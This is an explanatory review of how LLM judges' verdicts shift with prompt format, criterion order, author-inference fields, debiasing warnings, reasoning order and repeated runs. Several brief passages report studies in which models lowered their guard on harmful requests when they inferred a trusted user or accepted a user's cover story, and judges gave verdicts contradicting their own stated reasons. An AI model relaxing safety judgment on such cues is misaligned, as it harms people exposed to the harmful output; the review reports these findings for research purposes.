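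|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 8 of 10 | 1.9 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.0 | 9 of 10 | 2.2 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 9 of 10 | 6.8 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.5 | 5 of 10 | 6.9 | 10 of 10 |

The largest difference between joint and separate scores was 15.3 points, for GPT-4o's rating of how well the venture summary was structured. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because the measure is never negative and two random samples rarely match exactly.

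Reordering the criteria affected the two GPT-5 models much less than the older ones. For the GPT-5 models, it also mattered less than whether the criteria were scored in joint or separate prompts. If earlier scores were the main influence, changing which scores came earlier would probably have mattered more. Asking for the other nine scores may therefore account for much of the difference between joint and separate prompts. This reading is tentative, because a criterion can follow similar scores in both orders.

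All of these results come from a single text. They show that the models' scores for this venture depended on the format, but not how much other ventures' scores would change or whether the ventures would be ranked differently. The experiment also had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the joint or the separate scores were more accurate.

Question order has long been a concern in surveys of people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question but by only 3 points in answers to the second.

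Kang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair came in successive turns of a conversation rather than together in one prompt, so the second could not influence the answer to the first. For each pair, Kang entered every possible answer to the first question into the conversation and measured the probability of each answer to the second. This isolates the effect of an earlier answer much better than comparing whole prompts does.

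On 12 of the 18 pairs, swapping the order of the two questions changed the probability of at least one answer by more than 30 percentage points. These changes are not really comparable to the much smaller ones in the Gallup results, because the model was nearly certain of most of its answers on 17 of the 18 pairs. The large changes mostly reflect one near-certain answer replacing another.

Many of the effects also depended on the answer labels. For one pair, the changes on the two questions added up to 156 points with one assignment of "A" and "B", and to 5 points when Kang swapped the labels. A researcher who used only one labeling could easily mistake a label effect for an order effect. The audit is therefore good evidence that an earlier answer can reverse a later one, but poor evidence of how often this happens when a stronger judge evaluates a text.

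### Does accuracy suffer?

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, argue that researchers who label large collections of text can usually ask several questions in one call without making the judge much worse, so they can pay for far fewer calls. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one variable, but 4,000 if each covers 25 texts and all four variables.

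To test whether extra questions change the verdict, researchers had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 25, with 1, 4, 10 or 25 labels per tweet. Trained research assistants had already labeled the tweets for up to four variables: relevance, whether the tweet presents moderation as a problem or a solution, stance on a U.S. law about platform liability, and topic. The researchers scored the models only on these four. They added the other labels, such as sentiment and sarcasm, to increase the models' workload.

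With ten labels, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the single-label result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 labels, it fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven of the models and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano.

The longer prompt alone could have caused this loss, so the researchers added a control prompt. It asked for only the four original labels but included enough background text about content moderation to match the length of the 25-label prompt. All eight models did about as well as with the ordinary four-label prompt, so the loss came from the added tasks, not the added length.

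The 25-label prompt required the model to apply 21 more definitions than the four-label prompt and to write 625 labels per batch instead of 100. Either change could have lowered accuracy, and the control doesn't separate their effects. The comparison between one label and four is also harder to interpret than the later ones, because the single-label prompts used different worked examples.

Tweets are short, and the labels were mostly categories rather than degrees of quality. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made a similar comparison on more varied texts, including chemistry answers, medical advice, student essays and dialogue. Three recent judges scored 1,021 texts, covering 5,003 pairs of text and criterion, both with the whole rubric in one call and with a separate call for each criterion. With three judges and nine groups of texts, there were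 27 comparisons of accuracy between the two modes.

After correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the 27 differences were significant, and both favored the joint prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each became about 6 points more accurate on essays by English learners. Both had been scoring these essays too low, and the joint prompt made them less severe, which probably explains at least part of the gain. The effect varied by quality, with Luna's accuracy rising from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but falling from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

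Many individual verdicts changed even where accuracy did not. Rao and Callison-Burch reran the joint prompt on about a tenth of the texts to see how much of this change was random.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ, joint vs. separate | Verdicts that differ, joint prompt rerun | Change in overall accuracy with joint prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 |
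| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 |

On the texts with a rerun, switching between separate and joint questions changed more verdicts than a rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The companies could have updated their models in the eight days between the separate and joint runs, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the changes resemble those Yorke found when rerunning a benchmark, where verdicts changed in both directions and the overall score barely moved.

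Judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost was for the judge's reasoning and explanations, which each criterion requires in either mode. Combining the criteria is more likely to save over 80% when the instructions are long and the output is a few short labels, as with the tweets.

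### Accurate labels can still have false correlations

Joint elicitation can make scores rise and fall together while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy depends on how many errors a judge makes on each label, while the correlation between scores also depends on which texts those errors fall on.

Suppose two judges label 100 summaries as coherent or not and as factually consistent or not. The correct labels for the two qualities are unrelated, with 25 summaries in each of the four combinations. Each judge makes 10 errors on each label, so both are 90% accurate on both. The first judge's errors have no pattern. The second judge makes errors only on summaries that have one quality but not the other, and each error makes the two labels match.

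| Label given to the summary | Truth | Judge with unpatterned errors | Judge with halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and consistent | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Coherent only | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Consistent only | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Correlation between the labels | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Both judges label the right share of summaries as coherent, 50%, and the right share as consistent. But a researcher who used the second judge to test whether coherent summaries are more often consistent would find a substantial relationship that does not exist. Checking each label against human labels would not reveal the problem, because the two judges are equally accurate.

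Halo probably affects graded qualities more than clear labels. A judge can usually tell from the text whether a tweet is about content moderation, but whether a summary deserves a 6 or a 7 for coherence is less clear, so an earlier score can influence that decision more easily. This would explain why the effects in SummEval look so much worse than those on tweets, but no study here tested both kinds of judgment with the same models. Pipal and colleagues measured accuracy rather than correlations between labels, so their results don't rule out halo on tweets.

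The right choice therefore depends on what the study does with the verdicts.

| Use of the verdicts | Closest evidence | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Counting clear labels in short texts | Pipal and colleagues | Joint, with no more than about ten labels |
| Averaging rubric verdicts over many texts | Rao and Callison-Burch | Either, but the same one for every system compared |
| Relating one quality to another, or reporting a text's strengths and weaknesses | Stureborg and colleagues; Sunkavalli | Separate |
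| Comparing absolute scores with those from earlier work | Camuffo and colleagues | The same mode and order of fields as the earlier work |

The limit of ten labels comes from English tweets on one subject, and GPT-5-nano fell short of it even on those tweets. Researchers who have longer texts or a weak judge should compare joint and separate verdicts on a sample of their own material before relying on joint verdicts, which are cheaper.

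Asking for several judgments in one prompt is sometimes the only sensible choice. If a judge has to divide 100 points among several causes of a failure, the numbers must add up to 100, which separate calls would not ensure. Camuffo and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance whether their fields are meant to depend on one another.

Many studies need only one verdict and add other fields out of curiosity or for later analysis. The simplest solution for these studies is to collect the other fields in a second call. If a second call is too expensive, the verdict should come first. The same applies to fields that ask the judge to guess something about the author.

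## Does asking the judge to guess who wrote a text distort its verdict?

Researchers sometimes ask a judge to guess about a text's author as well as give a verdict. In a study of forum posts, they might request a toxicity score along with the poster's likely age, occupation and motive. The last three are *speculative fields*, extra fields that the judge cannot determine from the text. A judge's guess about who wrote a text or why is an *author inference*, and a judge can make one even when not asked to.

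Sometimes the guess is the measurement. For example, a prompt in *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) asks a model to classify the gender of academic authors from their names, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer. This section is instead about guesses that accompany a verdict on something else, such as quality or harm.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether asking a judge to guess who wrote a text changes the verdict. Other studies show that models can infer a good deal about authors from their writing, and that the same features of the text can affect verdicts. Neither finding shows that asking for the guess adds to that effect.

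### Can models infer who wrote a text?

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read 5,592 argumentative essays by U.S. school students on six topics and guess each student's gender and whether the student was a native English speaker. GPT-4o could answer "uncertain" to either question.

For gender, GPT-4o answered "uncertain" on 86% to 96% of the essays, depending on the topic. When it did guess, it was right 86% to 96% of the time. For first language, it gave a definite answer on at least 97% of the essays, and its weighted F1 ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. On five of the six topics, always answering "native" would have scored higher, between 0.89 and 0.96, because at least 93% of the students were native speakers.

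The guesses on those topics may still be informative, since a model can recognize many non-native writers but lose more points by mislabeling native ones. The clearest evidence comes from the sixth topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the students were non-native. GPT-4o scored 0.87 on that topic, while always answering "native" would have scored 0.64.

Models guess much better when a text contains stronger clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 artificial résumés, all without names, for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models then identified the candidate's ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with 0.91 to 0.98. Human volunteers did about as well.

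Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the stated languages alone, with an F1 of about 0.97, compared with 0.13 without any of the added details. Identifying gender depended on several weaker clues, and F1 rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.98 with all four kinds of detail. The clues were deliberately stereotypical, so ordinary résumés would probably be harder to judge this way.

Models can also identify some individual authors from their writing style, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models*. A judge may therefore still know something about a text's author after the name is removed.

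### Do unrequested inferences affect the verdict?

In a separate session, GPT-4o also scored the students' essays from 1 to 6, using a rubric and three scored examples. Yang and colleagues compared its scores with those of trained human raters. When GPT-4o had correctly identified the student's language background, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had not, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers.

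Recognizing a non-native writer may lead to worse scoring, but this result has another explanation. A correct guess means "native" for one group and "non-native" for the other, so the table rearranges the results by what GPT-4o guessed. It uses the coefficients from the study's regression, which gives extra weight to the smaller group. It counts every failure to guess correctly as the opposite guess, which is nearly accurate because GPT-4o rarely answered "uncertain" about language.

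| Student's actual background | Average error, guessed native | Average error, guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native | 0.37 | 0.71 |

In both groups, the error was larger for the essays that GPT-4o classified as non-native. Inferring that a writer was non-native may have changed how GPT-4o scored the essay. But these essays may also contain more unusual grammar or simpler vocabulary. If GPT-4o weighs these features differently from human raters, the errors would be larger even without any inference about the author.

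The direction of the error is also unclear. Some topics have negative average errors in the regression, so the sign must show whether scores were too high or too low, but Yang and colleagues describe the results only as larger or smaller errors. A larger error for non-native writers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o marked them down.

The pattern also varied by topic. It was statistically significant on three topics and significantly reversed on one. Two-thirds of the non-native writers had written about distance learning, so the overall result depends heavily on that topic. The study found little sign of gender bias in the scores, whether or not GPT-4o had guessed the writer's gender correctly.

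The résumé study offers better evidence that clues about the author can change a verdict, because Tan and colleagues kept the candidate's qualifications the same and changed only the personal details. Eighteen models compared each résumé with a version without personal details. On average, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups would arise by chance, but different models tended to favor the same groups. Chinese men ranked highest on average and Indian candidates lowest. When the models scored résumés one at a time, Chinese men again ranked highest and Malay women lowest.

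A model could favor a résumé for listing Mandarin without inferring anything about the candidate's ethnicity. None of the job advertisements required a particular language, but Mandarin may be useful in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. Similarly, a robotics club may suggest technical interest as well as gender. Tan and colleagues argue that such skills are unlikely to fully explain the results, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Even so, the experiment can't separate the effect of a clue from the effect of what the model infers from it.

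*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English, and rated their writers as less educated. Eighteen also rated the texts as more toxic. The education ratings are guesses about the writer, while the toxicity ratings are supposed to be about the text. The similar pattern suggests that dialect affects both ratings, but not that one causes the other.

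Writing style may matter more than an explicit sign of who the writer is. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) rewrote requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in styles that earlier research associates with women or men. The style associated with women, which included more hedges and questions such as "isn't it?", generally led to plainer and less formal documents. Asking the model to sign the document with a woman's or a man's name made no significant difference. The models were writing documents rather than judging them, but the result is a reason not to rely on removing names to hide a writer's identity from a judge.

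*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's inferences can affect its behavior. They found that changing a model's belief about a user's intent changed how often it refused the same request. Zhong and colleagues similarly report that some recent models are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. Both studies concern models responding to users, so they make an effect on judges more plausible but don't measure it.

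### Does requesting the guess add an effect?

None of the studies above shows whether asking the judge to guess who wrote a text affects its scoring. Yang and colleagues ran the guesses and the scoring in separate sessions, so the scoring prompt neither asked for a guess nor included GPT-4o's earlier one.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) provides the closest comparison. It studies models that classify users' requests as harmful or safe. The user is the author of the text, so inferring their intent means guessing why they wrote it. Before training any models, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of the prompt. The table shows the F1 for detecting harmful requests, averaged over two datasets.

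| What the model writes before the label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.631 |
| The user's intent | 0.670 |
| Reasoning | 0.687 |
| Reasoning and the user's intent | 0.669 |

The labels improved when the judge first stated the user's intent, which suggests that such a guess doesn't always make a verdict worse. But they improved more when the judge reasoned without separately stating the intent, and adding the intent to the reasoning lowered F1 by 0.018. The benefit may therefore come from writing about the request before labeling it, rather than from guessing the user's intent.

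The differences are small and come from one fairly small model. The comparison also lacks a prompt that asks for the intent after the label and one that asks for an unrelated field before the label. Intent is often relevant to whether a request is harmful, so an improvement here doesn't imply that guessing a student's occupation would improve an essay score.

Training on human-written intents had a larger effect. Llama's F1 was 0.750 when the researchers trained it to state the intent before the label, compared with 0.668 when they trained it to give only the label. This shows that accurate statements of intent are useful training data. It is weaker evidence about asking an untrained judge to guess, because the untrained model's guesses were not very close to human ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, two people's descriptions of a user's intent averaged 0.62, while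 the untrained model's descriptions averaged 0.50 when compared with people's.

The résumé study also tested asking models for a rationale of two or three sentences before the verdict. With the rationale, the average gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when models scored the résumés separately. Some models became more biased and others less, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. Even a clear result would not have shown how asking for an author guess affects the verdict, because the prompt asked the model to explain its decision, not to identify the candidate.

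### Why a requested guess might distort the verdict

A requested guess can turn a possibility into something the judge treats as fact. Suppose a judge is more generous to students than to teachers and would give a particular essay a 7 if a student wrote it and a 5 if a teacher did. From the text, the judge infers a 60% chance that the author is a student. If it takes both possibilities into account, its average score is:

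(0.6 × 7) + (0.4 × 5) = 6.2

Suppose the prompt requires the judge to state the author's occupation first. At temperature zero, the judge always chooses the more likely answer, "student", and then gives the essay a 7. The score has risen by 0.8 points, although the prompt has added no information about the essay. If the judge instead sampled "student" 60% of the time and "teacher" 40%, the average score would remain 6.2, but individual scores would be either 5 or 7.

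This example assumes that the judge weighs the possible authors correctly when it doesn't have to choose one. A real judge may already treat the most likely author as certain, in which case writing the guess down would change little.

Letting the judge answer "uncertain" could limit the problem. GPT-4o gave that answer for gender on most of the student essays. Without that option, it would have had to guess the gender of thousands of students from essays with few clues, and in a joint prompt, each guess would have been in the context when GPT-4o scored the essay.

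Stereotypes could make the distortion worse by leading the judge to count the same feature twice. For example, a judge might mark an essay down slightly for nonstandard grammar, guess from the grammar that the author is poorly educated, and then lower the score again because of that guess.

Asking the judge to guess who wrote a text can also change the question it answers. A judge told to rate an essay's quality should apply the same standard to everyone. Adding a field for the author's age may suggest that age matters, so the judge rates the essay as good or bad for a 12-year-old. Germani and Spitale found that when a prompt states the author's nationality, judges sometimes rate a statement against what they expect that author to believe. When the judge has to guess a trait like age or nationality, it supplies the cue itself and may get it wrong.

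Moving the guess after the verdict would help distinguish these explanations. The effect should disappear if the judge treats its written guess as fact, but remain if the request to guess changes the question the judge answers.

### When asking may be useful

Intent can be part of what a study means by harm. Someone who asks for help opening a lock may have lost their key or may be a burglar, and a definition of harmful requests may need to distinguish the two. Ferrao and colleagues told their human annotators to describe the user's main goal using only the request, without assuming any motivation the text did not support. This makes their answers less speculative than answers to an open question about motive would be.

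A stated intent can also help researchers diagnose errors. Ferrao and colleagues trained a model to state the user's intent before labeling a request, and it made 61 errors on the difficult requests in their own dataset. In 64% of these errors, the model labeled a harmful request as safe, often after describing the user's cover story as the real goal. An incorrect intent suggests that the model misidentified the user's goal, whereas a correct intent followed by the wrong label suggests that it misapplied the definition of harm.

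The intent a judge states is not always the reason for its label. In a set of real user conversations, the researchers found six cases in which two versions of the model described the intent in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels. Leaving out the intent field doesn't guarantee that the judge ignores intent. Holmov and colleagues point out that preventing a model from stating what it infers about a user may only make the inference harder to inspect. A researcher can ask for the inference in a separate call, which cannot affect the verdict, but the answer may differ from any inference the judge made while producing the verdict.

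Another approach is to define harm by the response rather than the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI graded responses on whether they violated a content policy. They separately classified each user's request as benign, malicious or potentially either, to report results for each category. They describe intent as relatively subjective, and their classifier tended to call some ambiguous requests malicious. If the same prompt had also asked for the safety grade, those mistakes could have affected it. Intent still mattered under the policy when a user clearly stated a wish to cause harm, but recognizing such a statement takes much less guesswork.

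Sometimes the verdict depends on something about the author that the text doesn't reveal. The same slur can be an attack from an outsider and a sign of solidarity from a member of the targeted group. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) therefore tested prompts that stated the author's relation to the targeted group. When the author's identity is known, supplying it is better than having the judge guess. When it isn't, "cannot tell" may be the correct verdict.

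Other studies measure readers' impressions of the author. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare pairs of professional documents and say which author seemed more competent, senior, smart and powerful. GPT-4 had written both documents in each pair, one in response to a request in the style associated with women and the other to a request in the style associated with men. The table shows its choices.

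| The author who seems more... | Request in women's style | Request in men's style | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 11 | 25 | 67 |
| Senior | 34 | 45 | 26 |
| Smart | 13 | 28 | 64 |
| Powerful | 34 | 39 | 32 |

The documents had no human authors, so nobody could check whether one author was more competent than another. The aim was to measure how the writing came across, so asking about the author did not distort what was being measured. To validate such a judge, a researcher would compare its answers with the impressions of human readers rather than with facts about authors. However, all four questions were in a single prompt, so one answer could still affect another.

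Van Koevering and Field treat these results as preliminary because the run covered only 105 pairs. If GPT-4 had no preference, the imbalances for competence and intelligence would each have about a 3% probability, excluding ties. The smaller differences for seniority and power could easily be due to chance.

### The missing experiment

An experiment with four prompts could show whether requesting an author guess changes verdicts, and why. Suppose a researcher has student essays with scores from trained human raters and wants to test a field for the author's occupation. Everything in the prompts is the same except the requested output:

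| Prompt | What the judge returns, in order |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Score |
| Guess first | Author's likely occupation, then score |
| Guess last | Score, then author's likely occupation |
| Irrelevant field first | First noun in the essay, then score |

The irrelevant field should be about as long as the guess and have no bearing on quality. The judge scores every essay twice with each of the four prompts, in separate calls and in random order. The repeated scores are used to measure random variation.

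Let E be the judge's average error, meaning its score minus the human score. The following comparisons separate the possible effects:

- **Requesting the guess:** E(guess last) − E(verdict alone)
- **Writing the guess before the score:** E(guess first) − E(guess last)
- **Writing any field before the score:** E(irrelevant field first) − E(verdict alone)
- **Guessing the author rather than filling in another field:** E(guess first) − E(irrelevant field first)

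For example, suppose the average errors are −0.10 for the verdict alone, −0.40 with the guess first, −0.12 with the guess last and −0.13 with the irrelevant field first. Requesting the guess lowers scores by only 0.02 points and writing an irrelevant field lowers them by 0.03, but writing the guess first instead of last lowers them by 0.28. This would be strong evidence that the written guess affects the score.

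Other results would support other explanations:

| Prompts that change scores compared with the verdict alone | Explanation supported |
|---|---|
| None | Requesting the guess has no detectable effect |
| Guess first only | The written guess influences the score |
| Guess first and guess last, by similar amounts | The request changes the question the judge answers |
| Guess first and irrelevant field first, by similar amounts | Any text written before the score has this effect |
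| All three, by similar amounts | Any extra field has this effect, wherever it appears |

Measured against the human scores, guessing the occupation first makes the judge more accurate if its scores move closer to the human ones, and distorts the verdict if they move further away. The researcher should compare the size of the error on individual essays as well as the average.

The average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. If two groups are equally large, a guess that raises native speakers' scores by 0.3 points and lowers non-native speakers' scores by the same amount would leave the overall average unchanged. The experiment therefore needs separate results for each group that the guess might affect.

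If human raters penalize a dialect unfairly, a judge with the same bias will appear accurate when measured against their scores. Researchers can check for this by adding pairs of essays that make the same argument in different dialects, provided the study doesn't count dialect as part of quality.

A small experiment could easily miss a real effect. For pass/fail verdicts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two prompts is approximately:

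SE = √(d/n)

Here n is the number of texts and d is the share of texts on which exactly one of the two prompts gives the correct verdict. With 500 texts and a d of 10%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 texts, that limit falls to about 1.4 points.

If the guess influences the score, a follow-up could test whether its content matters. The researcher would fill in the occupation for the judge, using "student" in one call and "teacher" in another for the same essay. If the score depends on the word, the judge is using the guess as information about the author. If both words change the score equally, the content of the guess probably matters less than its presence.

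Ferrao and colleagues used a similar procedure to train models. They sampled several possible intents for the same request, had the model produce a label with each intent held fixed, and used the resulting errors as training data. The same method could measure how often a different guess changes the verdict.

The experiment is easiest to interpret with a judge that doesn't reason before answering. If the judge does reason first, an effect in the guess-last condition could come from either the request to guess or a guess the judge made while reasoning.

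## Can warnings, reasoning or several judges remove the effects?

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. A random error may raise a text's score on one run and lower it on the next. A systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, as when a judge prefers whichever answer has more headings. Repeating the measurement can cancel random errors but not systematic ones.

### Telling the judge to be impartial

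An instruction to be impartial targets systematic errors and is easy to add, but it can make the bias worse. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, an AI governance nonprofit. When eight models chose between "Response A" and "Response B", they picked B about 61% of the time. Telling the models to "avoid any position biases" increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)". In one setup that had been more balanced, a debiasing instruction led the judge to choose option A only 26.6% of the time.

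Padolsey highlighted that last result as notable but does not report the earlier rate or the number of comparisons, so it shows that such an instruction can backfire, but not how often. The same instruction had different effects with other labels, and the warning about earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested also had mixed results.

A warning that names a specific bias may work better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on seven biases, with 500 samples for each. It also tested self-critique, in which the judge reviews its first verdict for the named bias and then decides again. The table covers three of the biases. It gives the percentage of correct choices for citations and formatting, while for answer order it gives the percentage of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

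| Possible bias | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Made-up citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Made-up citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
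| Answer order | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
| Answer order | gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Answer order | Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

Across all seven biases and three judges, the warning improved 13 of the 21 results and worsened seven by at most 1.8 points each. Self-critique improved 20 of the 21.

The large gains on citations are hard to interpret because the researchers always added the made-up citations to the wrong answer. A judge told to beware of citations could score better just by rejecting whichever answer had one. The test would also need correct answers with genuine citations to rule this out. Self-critique has the same problem because its prompt names the bias. When Claude instead checked for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on citations rose by only 2.0 points.

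The results on answer order don't have this problem, because neither position is more likely to be correct. In those tests, the warning helped two judges and hurt one. A general self-critique raised Claude's consistency from 87.4% to 93.2%, which is better evidence that self-critique can reduce a bias.

Instructions are less effective against preferences that come from a model's training. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 got a 1, while the claim that it cannot got a 6. Neither claim came with a supporting argument, and human raters gave both a 1.

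None of the four prompts tested removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, not even the one that told judges to rate the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed. In three versions of the Tulu 3 model, the average gap was between 1.8 and 3.4 points, and changing the prompt moved it by less than half a point.

Zahraei and colleagues also report that instructions to ignore agreement widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. This is weak evidence against the instructions, because an instruction with no effect would widen the gap about half the time by chance. The size of the remaining gap is better evidence against them.

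To test whether the judges were swayed only because true claims are more persuasive, the researchers trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on documents praising a fictional man. Its rating of the bare claim that he was honest rose from 1 to 6. After training on critical documents instead, its rating of the claim that he was a criminal rose from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Accuracy cannot explain the shifts because there were no facts about the man to get right.

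The bias also affects judgments of quality. When well-written essays had the same structure but different conclusions, their scores differed by an average of 3.4 points with Gemma 2 9B but only 0.2 with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Asking for reasons

Reasoning can correct errors that come from too little work, such as overlooking a false step in a proof. It is less likely to correct a preference, because a judge can write a plausible argument for the answer it already favors.

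*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared a basic prompt with one that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The basic prompt also asked for some reasoning, so the study tested more reasoning against less. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference on MT-Bench, which has human preferences, and on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the worse answer looks better on the surface.

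| Judge | MT-Bench: basic → step by step | LLMBar: basic → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 → 65.2 | 74.0 → 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 → 65.5 | 80.0 → 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 65.4 | 73.4 → 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 → 66.0 | 66.5 → 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 → 66.2 | 83.5 → 83.5 |

Only Claude's gains were statistically significant. Claude started well below the other judges on MT-Bench, and the analysis brought it up to about their level.

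Step-by-step analysis also reduced the models' preference for formatted text but did not remove it. When two answers had the same content, Claude's net preference for the one with headings and lists (the share of pairs where the formatted answer won minus the share where it lost) fell from 68 to 49 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 76 to 60.

The order of the reasoning and the verdict matters too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small judges, Qwen 2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on deciding whether medical and scientific answers met the criteria in a rubric. The judges gave only a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, or a critique followed by a verdict.

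Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made judges more likely to accept a criterion as met, whether or not it was, than putting the critique first, so the order can change a study's pass rate. Giving only a verdict produced the most repeatable results. The labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of three larger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models, which may be wrong.

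Zhang and colleagues also used the judges' verdicts to train other models. In 12 of 16 settings, the trained models scored highest when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, Qwen. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. This can explain why putting the critique first did worse, but not why giving only a verdict also did worse. With Qwen as the judge, putting the verdict first beat giving only a verdict in seven of eight settings and tied in the other, although neither format has a critique before the verdict. Merely requesting a critique may have changed the verdicts, or some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

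A critique can cause a verdict only if it comes first, and even then the model might have given the same verdict after a different critique. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that when each judge was run five times on the same answers at temperature zero, its explanations varied but its verdicts stayed stable. This suggests that no particular explanation was necessary for the verdict, although the judges were older models and some explanations may have differed only in wording.

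Sometimes the verdict even conflicts with the judge's stated reason. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning behind high scores for claims with no supporting argument. In 88% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence. A researcher can test whether a reason affects the verdict by replacing it with a different one and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Repeating the same judge

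In majority voting, the researcher runs the judge several times on the same text and takes the most common verdict. This reduces random errors if the judge is usually right about the text, but increases errors if the judge is usually wrong. If the judge is right on 70% of runs, the majority of three runs is right 78.4% of the time. If it is right on 30% of runs, the majority is right 21.6% of the time.

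*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates how many runs are enough. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many runs it took to match that majority more often. Pairs are "stable" if fewer than 10% of runs differed from the majority.

| Pairs | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
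|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable pairs | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable pairs | 15 | More than 50 |

The overall figure of 11 runs is therefore too many for the stable pairs and too few for the unstable ones. It is also based on agreement with the judge's own majority, not with the correct answer. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the average share of runs outside the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but repeated runs were still needed.

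One way to use fewer runs is to judge everything a few times, then add runs only where the verdicts disagree. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them, so only ten needed more runs. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs, so a study that reports only a clear overall winner may not need repeats.

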